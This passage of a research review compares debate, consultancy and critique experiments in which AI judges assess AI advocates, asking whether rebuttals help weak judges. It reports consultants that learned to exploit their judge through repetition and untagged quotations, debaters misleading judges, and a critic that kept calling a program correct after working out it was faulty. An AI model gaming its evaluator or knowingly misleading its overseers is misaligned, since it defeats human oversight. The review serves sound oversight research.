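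The consultants were trained in much the same way, except that the judge read only one consultant's speeches, so no opponent could affect the score.

Both kinds of advocate became more persuasive. The debaters' win rate against other saved versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. The judge sided with the consultants 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end. But only the debaters' progress helped the judge find the right answer. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points in debate between the start and end of preference optimisation, but showed no clear trend in consultancy.

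### Where the nine points came from

The overall accuracies are averages over versions of the models from different stages of training. Accuracy rose four points from single to ensembled consultancy, three more from ensembled to double consultancy, and two more from double consultancy to debate.

The first four points came from hearing a case for each answer, even though the judge never saw the two cases together. Averaging can correct a judge who believes consultants too readily, as in the earlier example, or one who is too sceptical, as this judge was at the start of training. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 45% after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer 20% after hearing the case for that. In single consultancy, the judge rejects both consultants, so it is right only when the consultant argues for the wrong answer. In ensembled consultancy, the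 correct answer wins with 62.5%, the average of 45% from the first case and 80% from the second (100% minus the wrong answer's 20%).

Ensembled consultancy also doubles the number of speeches that go into each decision, from two to four. This probably mattered little, because Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether each consultant gave one speech or two.

Reading the cases side by side added another three points. Under the signal detection model, this should have made no difference, so one case was probably changing how the judge read the other.

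Reading two opposing arguments can help a judge notice a flaw in one of them, even if neither debater points it out. In one debate, the question is what a character named Edmund wanted to ask his girlfriend, Linda. One debater argues that he wanted to ask her to live with him for a while, and the other that he wanted to ask her to marry him forever. The debater arguing for marriage quotes a proposal Edmund has rehearsed, in which he tells Linda he will need a wife "for at least a year or two". On its own, the quote suggests that he wants to get married. The other debater quotes another rehearsed proposal, which ends "Will you be provisionally mine?" After reading that, a judge is more likely to notice that a year or two is not forever.

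That leaves a difference of two percentage points between double consultancy and debate, or about nine of the 433 questions. A single measurement of around 76% accuracy on 433 questions has a standard error of about two points. Arnesen and colleagues' comparison is more precise because they used the same questions in every format and several versions of each model, but the difference is still small.

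### Easy and hard questions

Results differed between easy and hard questions, which the average does not show. Before preference optimisation, Arnesen and colleagues let the debate model choose which answer to defend. They classed the 66% of questions for which it chose the correct answer as easy, and the rest as hard.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
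| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, hearing a second case adds 5.7 points, reading the cases together adds 3.0, and debate adds another 0.3. On hard questions, the corresponding gains are 2.6, 2.7 and 3.7 points. Nearly all of debate's overall lead over double consultancy therefore comes from the hard questions.

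Under the signal detection model, an unbiased judge who is right 56.7% of the time with one case should be right only about 59% of the time with two. Ensembled consultancy matches that prediction, but accuracy with debate is six points higher, so a second case alone could not have produced debate's full gain.

If replies help at all, they should help most on the hard questions. On these, the model itself preferred to defend the wrong answer, so the case for that answer was probably tempting and needed a rebuttal. However, there were only about 147 hard questions, so the 3.7-point lead amounts to five or six of them. The debaters' different training could also explain the lead.

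### An opponent in training but no chance to reply

The two-point gap between debate and double consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttal, because debaters had an opponent in training and consultants didn't. The accuracy trends suggest that training mattered more. If accuracy in debate rose steadily by four points and averaged 77%, it started near 75% and ended near 79%. Accuracy in double consultancy averaged 75%, with no clear upward trend. By this rough calculation, debate had almost no lead before preference optimisation, even though the debaters could already reply to each other.

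Arnesen and colleagues also trained new debaters and consultants to give one speech each, with no replies, using the same procedures as before. A one-turn debate looks exactly like double consultancy to the judge, so the two differ only in how the advocates learned to write their speeches.

At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with the debaters and the consultants. From halfway through, judges were more accurate with every saved version of the debaters than with any saved version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultants.

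Training against an opponent can therefore improve accuracy even when nobody replies during the test. Such training could explain the whole two-point gap in the main experiment, but this result doesn't prove that it did.

The one-turn experiment is also better evidence about rebuttal than the two-point gap. Debaters in both the one-turn and two-turn debates had trained against opponents, but only those in two-turn debates could reply. Judges were about equally accurate after both, even though the second turn gave them two more speeches, with room for new quotations as well as rebuttals.

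The comparison is still imperfect because a debater trained for one turn has to put its best evidence in the opening speech, while a debater trained for two can save some for later. If the two-turn debaters did this, their openings were weaker, and the second turn may have made up for it. Experimenters could rule this out by reusing the two-turn debaters and hiding the opponent's opening from them when they write their second speeches. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the missing replies.

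Training against an opponent might also teach debaters to answer objections in advance. Arnesen and colleagues instructed debaters to criticise the other side's arguments even in the opening speech. In the debate about Edmund, one trained debater says in its opening that the opponent's quotation is "not found in the text", although the opponent has not yet quoted anything. That attempt was useless, but a better debater could learn to predict the other side's best quotation and explain it.

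### What the advocates learned

By the end of preference optimisation, the debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, but the results varied so much that the decline was barely significant. The consultants also became repetitive. In the final version, 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

In two published transcripts, the final consultant's second speech repeats the opening speech word for word, despite an instruction to present new material. In one of them, the consultant also puts lines from the story in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that mark a quotation as genuine for the judge. Before preference optimisation, the consultant had tagged one of the same lines.

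The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, yet it accepted the consultants' answers more often as they quoted less. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' suggestion that training against an opponent discourages such habits. They also point out that if repetition works equally well for true and false answers, rewarding it cannot make the judge more accurate.

They looked for further signs of judge hacking by having a second judge, an unmodified version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, assess the same advocates. If an advocate wins because its arguments are good, it should do well with both judges. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the judge they trained with.

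The difference in correlations may exaggerate this, because the debaters' win rates differed more between versions than the consultants' did. When win rates are closer together, the same amount of noise changes their order more and lowers the correlation.

By the end of training, the judge in double consultancy was often reading two consultants' cases with few quotations and a lot of repetition. Accuracy was still within two points of debate, so double consultancy probably underestimates how much two good cases can help a judge without replies. One-turn debates give a better estimate because their advocates had trained against opponents, and judges were as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates.

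### Whether the rebuttals were any good

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that explicit refutation "does not yet seem to play a role" in the judge's decisions in their setting. They suggest that the debaters may not have produced meaningful rebuttals, or that the judge may not have benefited from reading them. Neither explanation would mean that rebuttal is useless in general.

The published debates contain some very weak rebuttals. In the debate about Edmund, the debater arguing that he wanted to marry Linda forever quotes the line about needing a wife for a year or two. The other debater claims that the quotation isn't in the story, then gives what it calls the actual text, which is the same sentence. The software had already marked the quotation as genuine, so the judge could tell that the objection was false. The debater could have replied that "a year or two" contradicts "forever".

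The same reply does include a useful quotation, in which Edmund thinks that Linda would agree only to a "Non-Permanent" marriage. But the debater had already quoted it in its opening speech, so a judge who had read the openings learned almost nothing new from the reply.

Another debate is about how many times Mrs. Perkins runs into a character named Darling. The debater arguing for "once" has to explain away a scene in the ship's lounge, and does so by saying that Darling is meeting a man named Carlton there, not Mrs. Perkins. As evidence, it quotes a sentence in which Darling and Carlton sit down across from "her". The opponent had used the same sentence to show that Mrs. Perkins was there. In its second speech, the opponent offers no new quotations and repeats several times that the argument for "once" rests on a misreading.

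These debates cover only two questions, which Arnesen and colleagues chose at random, but they fit a more general assessment by Julian Michael, one of the researchers. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that studies of debate had found that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating". Michael expected debate to need about as much investment as companies already put into RLHF before it could compete.

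The age of the models matters because rebuttal takes more skill than an opening speech. A small model can copy a relevant line from a story, which may be enough to present a case for each answer. To rebut, a debater has to understand the opponent's argument, find what is wrong with it and locate evidence that shows the problem. A stronger model might therefore improve much more at rebuttal than at opening speeches.

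### Whether the judge could use them

A judge should ignore a false claim that a genuine quotation is missing. So if most of the replies were bad, their lack of influence doesn't show that the judge would have ignored good ones.

There are other reasons to doubt AI judges, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate did not make weaker AI judges more accurate overall. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only the AI judges that checked what a critic said, not those that just summarised it.

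A judge may also have little need for rebuttals if it reasons better than the debaters. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, could probably tell that a year or two is not forever without an 8-billion-parameter debater pointing it out. But debate is meant for judges that reason less well than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that a rebuttal turn helped in training when they deliberately weakened the judge.

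Weak rebuttals and an unresponsive judge can also reinforce each other. The debaters learned from the judge's confidence, so if a good reply and a bad one left the judge equally confident, the training target was 50% and training did not favor the good one. The signal was also noisier for replies than for openings, because each reply's score came from a single debate, while each opening's score was averaged over two.

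### What the comparison leaves in place

Even with good rebuttals and an attentive judge, this experiment might have found only a small benefit from replies, because double consultancy doesn't remove all criticism of the other side. Arnesen and colleagues told each consultant the opposing answer and instructed it to attack that answer as well as defend its own. In one transcript, the question is why a character named Skkiru thinks an official rigged a job lottery. The consultant must defend the answer that the official was jealous, and the opposing answer is that he was egotistical. The consultant argues that the story contains no evidence of egotism and that the official's behaviour fits jealousy better.

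With only two possible answers and a short story, an advocate can often guess what the other side will argue. The two-point gap between double consultancy and debate therefore measures at most the value of seeing the opponent's actual speech, not the value of criticism as a whole. The gap might be larger for open-ended questions, which are harder to prepare for.

Hiding the story from the judge also favours quotation over rebuttal. A judge who cannot read the story cannot check a remark such as "that is a misreading" unless a quotation comes with it. An advocate helps most by showing the judge the relevant lines, and a good advocate can do that in the opening speech. When the judge can see all the evidence but has trouble following the reasoning, a reply that points to an error may help more. On coding problems, for instance, Elasky and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding a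 second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

Further experiments on the same 433 questions could show why the replies added so little. If the rebuttals were weak, accuracy should rise when people or current models write new replies to the original openings, with a judge about as able as the original one. If the judge was ignoring good points, accuracy should rise when people or a stronger model judge the original transcripts, and fall again when the second speeches are removed. Arnesen and colleagues' test with GPT-4o doesn't settle this, because it compared the advocates' win rates, not the judge's accuracy. If replies still didn't help when strong debaters argued before a judge who checks their claims, that would be much better evidence that questions of this kind don't need rebuttal.

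## Experiments that change the number and order of turns

In a simultaneous debate that stops after one round, the judge sees a case for each answer but no replies. If replies produce most of debate's advantage, most of that advantage should disappear in one-round debates, and judges should do better as the number of rounds grows.

Several groups have run this test with AI judges and with debaters not trained to debate. The same model writes the speeches in both the short and long debates, so differences in training can't explain the result. By contrast, Arnesen and colleagues had to train separate debaters for one-turn and two-turn debates. They found judges about equally accurate after both.

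Extra rounds add more text and more chances to quote as well as more replies, so if accuracy rises with the number of rounds, replies may not be the reason. A long transcript could also confuse a weak judge even if the replies were good. If accuracy stays level, neither the replies nor the extra evidence made much difference on balance.

### Up to six rounds about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues, whose study included the Teena debate, also used AI judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and judge, the judge was right 76% of the time after a three-round debate and 54% after consultancy. It was right 48% of the time without any help, which is about chance, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between those last two scores.

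The debaters and consultants had no special training. To make each speech more persuasive, they wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which had not read the story either, picked the one it found most convincing.

Debate's 22-point lead is far larger than the signal detection model predicts for an unbiased judge, whose accuracy would rise from 54% with one case to only about 56% with two. The rest of the lead would have to come from either the replies or the removal of a bias, and changing the number of rounds helps to show which.

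Khan and colleagues chose three rounds so that debaters could attack in the second and defend themselves in the third. They also tried debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds.

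GPT-4 Turbo did about as well without replies as with them, so the 22 points probably came from reading both sides rather than from rebuttal, at least for these models and stories.

A very credulous judge could gain that much from a second case. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of correct cases and 91% of wrong ones. It is right 54% of the time in consultancy. Under the signal detection model, its accuracy would be about 76% if comparing two cases cancelled out its credulity. These acceptance rates are invented to fit the two accuracies, but Khan and colleagues found that their judges were credulous, sometimes believing quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They also found that consultancy became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

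Khan and colleagues suggest two reasons why longer debates didn't help. Weaker judges may struggle to reason about a growing transcript. The debater with the wrong answer may also become more persuasive in later rounds, because the debater with the right answer often fails to find the best quotations. If so, debaters who were better at finding evidence might benefit from more rounds.

Another measurement from the same study seems to contradict the second reason. GPT-4 Turbo, the model that picked the drafts, also estimated how convincing each one was. From round to round, its estimates fell for debaters defending wrong answers and rose for those defending correct ones. But the decline in accuracy occurred in weaker judges, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady. GPT-4 Turbo may also have become more confident in verdicts it had already reached, which would change its estimates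 without changing its accuracy.

Consultancy probably improved for a different reason. The judge in consultancy asks a question after each speech, and Khan and colleagues think these questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Consultants became less persuasive in later rounds whether their answer was right or wrong. The judge's questions may therefore have challenged the consultant somewhat as an opponent would. As a result, debate's lead over consultancy shrank with more rounds, whereas it should have grown if the rebuttal explanation were right.

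Khan and colleagues also tested how much the arguments themselves mattered. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could write arguments but not quote the story. It was higher when debaters could only quote than when they could do both, so on this task the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. A debater who can only quote can still answer one quotation with another, but cannot explain why the first is misleading.

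Repeating the judgment was a better use of computing power than lengthening the debate. Taking the majority verdict from three GPT-4 Turbo judgments of the same transcript raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Three turns against one on nine tasks

Stories may be a poor test of whether rebuttal helps. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that if judges can answer QuALITY's questions about stories after the opening speeches, exposing flaws in the other side's case may give a debater no advantage. They therefore added eight other tasks and used 128 questions from each of the nine.

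In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read the source text, which was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert explanation of a difficult science question. In five others, the judge and the debaters had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was their ability. These tasks covered general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

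Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). In the main experiment, debates had three rounds, and both debaters argued simultaneously in each. Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks, but its advantage over a judge working alone depended on the judge and on whether a text was hidden from the judge.

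| Judge | Debate against no help, hidden text | Debate against no help, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the text is hidden from the judge, debate provides evidence the judge could not otherwise get, so most judges benefit. The right-hand column is closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, in which the judge can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges there, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a little or not at all. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and its results with debate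 and with no help did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on whether the AI chooses which answer to defend. On the tasks with a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy, where it argued for its preferred answer, than in the corresponding debates, because they usually agreed with the consultant. When the preferred answer was wrong, judges were much more accurate in debate, because they also heard an argument for the correct answer.

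Kenton and colleagues cut debates and consultancies from three turns to one and found no significant effect on accuracy in either. Longer debates therefore did not significantly help, even on tasks where the judge could see everything and had to follow the reasoning.

A gain of two percentage points, like the one between double consultancy and debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, could easily have gone undetected. If accuracy is around 75% and the two versions are independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is about six points on the three tasks with a hidden text and five on the five tasks without one. Using the same questions in both versions should narrow these margins somewhat.

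As in double consultancy, the opening speeches may also have contained much of the criticism that a reply would normally provide. Each answer in the logic task was a chain of reasoning, with false steps in the wrong one, and each answer in the mathematics task was a short computer program. Debaters could therefore point to an error in the opposing answer in their first speech, as a critic does in a proposer-critic debate. When the decisive error is in the answer itself, rebutting the opponent's arguments for that answer may add little.

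Some debates contained good criticism that the judge failed to use. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from the logic task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11, the cause was a logical error by the judge, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The causes were more varied in another 12 misjudged debates, which were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity.

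So the debaters may have had something useful to say in reply, despite the lack of an effect. A judge that overlooks a correct objection in one speech may well overlook it in the next. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

Kenton and colleagues call the result for the number of turns a mildly negative sign for debate. They say it might change if training teaches debaters to use later rounds to attack what their opponent has just said. Three turns are too few to test whether a much longer exchange, such as the halving procedure, would help.

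### A first round that already contains a reply

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did find an improvement over several rounds. The judge decided whether a chatbot had given a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. A critic looked for safety violations in the response, a defender challenged the critic's claims, and the judge read their exchange. All three were copies of Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba.

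Lin and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels for 11,100 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Maximum number of rounds | Agreement with human labels (κ) | Change from previous row | Cost of 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 | $2.87 |
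| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 | $4.66 |

Three rounds of debate produced a total gain of 0.162 over no debate, and the first round supplied 0.125 of that (77%). The second and third rounds supplied about 12% each. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after the third round to noise and accumulating errors, which would fit the trouble that GPT-3.5 Turbo had with long debates. But the decline is small, about 0.01, and they give no margins of error.

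Unlike in a simultaneous debate, the defender in the first round of this experiment reads the critic's claims before answering them, so the round introduces two opposing views and a direct reply together. The version with no rounds has only the judge. The 77% therefore can't be credited to two-sidedness alone, and some of it may come from having a model analyse the response at greater length before the verdict.

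The later rounds are better evidence about the effect of replies, because both sides have already spoken by then. They added 0.038, or 23% of the total gain. This is probably the clearest sign in these experiments that continuing an exchange can help an AI judge, though the extra rounds also let the critic and defender make new points.

The number of rounds in the table is a maximum, because an exchange ended early if the critic and defender agreed on the level of risk or began to repeat themselves. Many probably did end early, because allowing a fourth round added only $0.23 per 10,000 verdicts, compared with $0.73 for the second. The later rounds may therefore have affected only the more disputed cases, and may have helped in those by more than the average gain across all cases.

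This experiment also differs from debates in which each debater must defend an assigned answer to the end, because here the debaters can agree. If a defender concedes that a response is dangerous, the judge learns something from the concession itself.

In another kind of AI debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no judge or assigned sides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a vote on the models' original answers, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. Voting without discussion averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, while the best form of discussion reached 73.8% and 69.9%. For Qwen, the whole gap came from the set of simple arithmetic questions, and the two methods were practically equal on the other six sets. Choi and colleagues also prove that discussion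 leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged in a mathematical model where each participant only counts how many others gave each answer. Because this model leaves out the possibility that a good argument changes someone's mind, the proof is weak evidence about rebuttal before a judge.

### What the second speaker gains

Researchers can also test the effect of replies by having debaters speak in sequence. In a simultaneous debate of three rounds, each debater can answer the opponent's first two speeches but not the last. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's speeches, but the first speaker still can't answer the second speaker's last one.

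The second speaker therefore gets one more chance to attack and has the last word. The extra reply may expose a falsehood if that speaker is defending the correct answer. But a speaker defending the wrong answer can use the last word to make a misleading claim that the opponent cannot correct. Training could make this worse if debaters learned to save such claims for the end.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential turns and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They concluded that the asymmetry between the speakers did not matter in their experiments.

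Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They used 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater spoke three times.

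The four models formed six pairs. Each pair held 290 sequential debates, and each model in the pair spoke first in half of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 debates per pair, but in five of the six pairs it won far more. With 290 debates, 162 wins (56%) would be enough for statistical significance, and Carro and colleagues describe the results as far beyond what chance would produce.

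The exception was o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most unequal pair, with o3 winning 76% of their sequential debates. Speaking second probably matters most in close debates, and this pair had few of them.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) had earlier found a similar bias in GPT-3.5, which significantly favoured the side that spoke last. But the human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) did better when the correct side spoke first (63% right) than when it spoke second (41%).

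### Whether replying was the advantage

The second speakers in Carro and colleagues' experiment may have won for reasons other than their replies, such as the judge favouring whatever it reads last. Carro and colleagues could correct for this in simultaneous debates by swapping the order of the speeches and judging them again, but not in sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. Comparing the second speaker's advantage in sequential debates with the advantage of being printed second in simultaneous ones would show how much the reply adds.

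The way the debaters got their positions may also have favoured the second speaker. In sequential debates, the opening debater chose a position, and the other had to defend the opposite one. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge that Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the opener's own views. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution read about a vindictive judge who liked vigilante justice. Openers often switched to the side the described judge would prefer, which left the second speaker defending the opener's original view.

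The real judge was given no such personality and told to be objective. It also tended to favour the same position whoever defended it. In sequential debates, an average of about 86% of its verdicts on a question went to the same position. If the judge usually shared the debaters' original views, the openers were often giving up the easier position to their opponents.

Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model opening, but this doesn't necessarily separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the position defended. Suppose both models choose the vigilante's position when they open. Each model then defends each position once, but the opener defends the vigilante both times. If the judge dislikes vigilantes, the second speaker wins both debates, even if order has no effect. The size of the second-speaker advantage is therefore uncertain. Assigning positions at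 random would remove this problem.

### How the last word can matter without changing average accuracy

Even if the second-speaker advantage is entirely real, it doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues' result about how often the judge was right. Carro and colleagues measured who won, and couldn't measure accuracy because their questions had no agreed answers.

A judge's bias towards the last speaker has little effect on its average accuracy if the correct side speaks last in half the debates, because the bias helps the correct side in those debates and hurts it in the others. Suppose a judge who is normally right 75% of the time becomes ten points more likely to pick whoever speaks last. The judge is then right 85% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 65% when the correct side speaks first, which still averages 75%. But the last speaker wins 60% of the debates, because they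 win 85% of those in which they are right and 35% of those in which they are wrong.

If the bias toward the last speaker works like extra strength added to that speaker's case, its helpful and harmful effects don't cancel out completely. A judge who already favours the correct side in most debates reaches more correct verdicts, which the bias could overturn, than wrong ones, which it could fix. The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of the lost accuracy.

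| Bias towards the last speaker | Accuracy, correct side last | Accuracy, correct side first | Average accuracy | Last speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Moderate | 84% | 65% | 74% | 59% |
| Strong | 95% | 37% | 66% | 79% |

With the moderate bias, the last speaker would win about 172 of 290 debates, more than three standard deviations above the 145 expected without bias. Carro and colleagues would have noticed this easily. The same bias would lower average accuracy by only about one point, too little for Kenton and colleagues to have detected. They might well have noticed a strong bias, which would lower accuracy by nine points.

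The two experiments also differ in how they ordered the speeches. Kenton and colleagues always printed the same debater's speech first in each round, even when the turns were simultaneous, and randomised which answer came first. Any preference for the second speech would therefore have affected both simultaneous and sequential turns. Their judges often favoured one position in the transcript, more so in debate than in the other protocols. Average accuracy stayed about the same when every question was presented in both orders, as expected if the bias mostly cancelled out.

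Averages can also hide a benefit from replies. Seeing the opponent's speech may help an honest debater expose an error, which should raise accuracy when the correct side speaks second, but it may also help a dishonest debater mislead the judge, which should lower accuracy when the wrong side speaks second. Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that any such effects roughly cancelled out.

Comparing accuracy separately for each speaking order would show whether replies favour the truth or judges simply prefer the last speaker. A simple preference for the last speaker should raise accuracy when the correct side speaks last by about as much as it lowers accuracy when the incorrect side does, or slightly less. If replies favour the truth, the rise should be larger than the fall. Experimenters could test this with the same questions and opening speeches, changing only whether the second debater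 sees the first speech before writing.

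## Experiments with a single critique and no reply

In the shortest debate that contains a direct reply, one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the judge then decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, May 2026) compared this with a longer debate in which the proposer and critic go on to answer each other. Judges did about equally well with both.

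The judge in these experiments must determine whether a single solution is correct, rather than choose between two answers. A developer needs the same kind of verdict to decide whether to reward a model in training.

### Programs and puzzles that the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The judge sees the full problem and the proposed solution, so a critic can't help by quoting evidence the judge hasn't seen.

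In each of five pairings, a strong model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

The proposer first writes a solution. In a full debate, the critic then reads it, agrees or disagrees, and can give reasons. Two rounds of simultaneous speeches follow. The instructions tell the critic that it wins by being right, so it has no reason to attack a solution it thinks is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer gives two speeches.

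Elasky and colleagues also tested both formats without the speeches. The judge then sees only the solution in consultancy, and both the solution and the critique in debate. They call the debate version "openings-only debate."

### Why not accuracy?

Judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, and most of the proposed solutions were correct. If 74 out of 100 programs are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate without catching any errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

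The calculation starts with an F1 score for each of the two groups:

F1 = 2 × (solutions in the group judged correctly) / (2 × that number + all the judge's errors)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who accepts every program scores 148/174, or 0.85, on correct programs and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

The larger Qwen models give a realistic example. Out of every 100 programs, about 74 were correct and 26 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted about 70 of the correct programs but rejected only 10 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.69. After debate, it still accepted about 70 correct programs and rejected about 18 wrong ones, which raised macro-F1 to 0.83. Accuracy rose by less, from about 80% to 88%, because wrong programs were a minority.

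Macro-F1 can mislead too. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments pointed out that a judge who guesses at random scores higher by accepting half the solutions than by accepting nearly all of them. Debate might therefore look better just because it makes judges accept fewer solutions. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the scores of random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones. For the larger Qwen models, these scores were 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of one point, whereas the gap between the real judges' scores was 14 points.

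### Three pairings that gained and two that did not

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
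| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 macro-F1 points in the first three pairings, although the lead for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The differences in the last two pairings were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues estimate that they would probably have detected a gain of three to five points.

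Where debate helped, it did so mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. Wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all solutions with Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen models. Judges rarely rejected correct solutions in either format. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

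### Removing the later speeches

In the three pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. One verdict out of 120 changed with Gemini, seven out of 119 with Opus, and 36 out of 976 with the larger Qwen models. Some changes corrected mistakes and others introduced them, so error rates moved by less than one percentage point.

The later speeches had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They changed its verdict on 132 of 988 programs, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, but its error rate fell by only 0.2 points. The speeches also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

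The rules of the debate may be partly responsible, because they don't let the critic change its position. In one published debate, the critic first says that a faulty program is correct. While preparing its next speech, it works out that the program accepts some impossible inputs, but it reasons that it has to defend its original position and still tells the judge that the program is correct. The judge finds the error anyway, but a later speech might be more useful if critics could use it to admit a mistake.

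### What the critique contains

The critique is itself a direct reply, so this result doesn't show that debate works without direct replies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the critic can see the solution when it takes its position, so they count every later round as rebuttal. Openings-only debate keeps the first direct reply, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy removed them all.

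The experiment is therefore evidence against prolonging the exchange. Its result also fits the theoretical prediction that the first reply gives nearly all the benefit when the whole solution fits on the page. The experiment does not show how much worse judges would do if the critic had not read the solution.

The judge may also have relied more on the critic's verdict than on its reasons. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique was within about three points of the critic's own, as one would expect if the judge had simply copied the critic's verdict.

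The Opus results support the same conclusion. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected many correct grids. Adding the critique made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept a correct grid, and also 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Most of the improvement over seeing the solution alone therefore came from the critic agreeing with the proposer, which gave the judge neither an opposing case nor a rebuttal.

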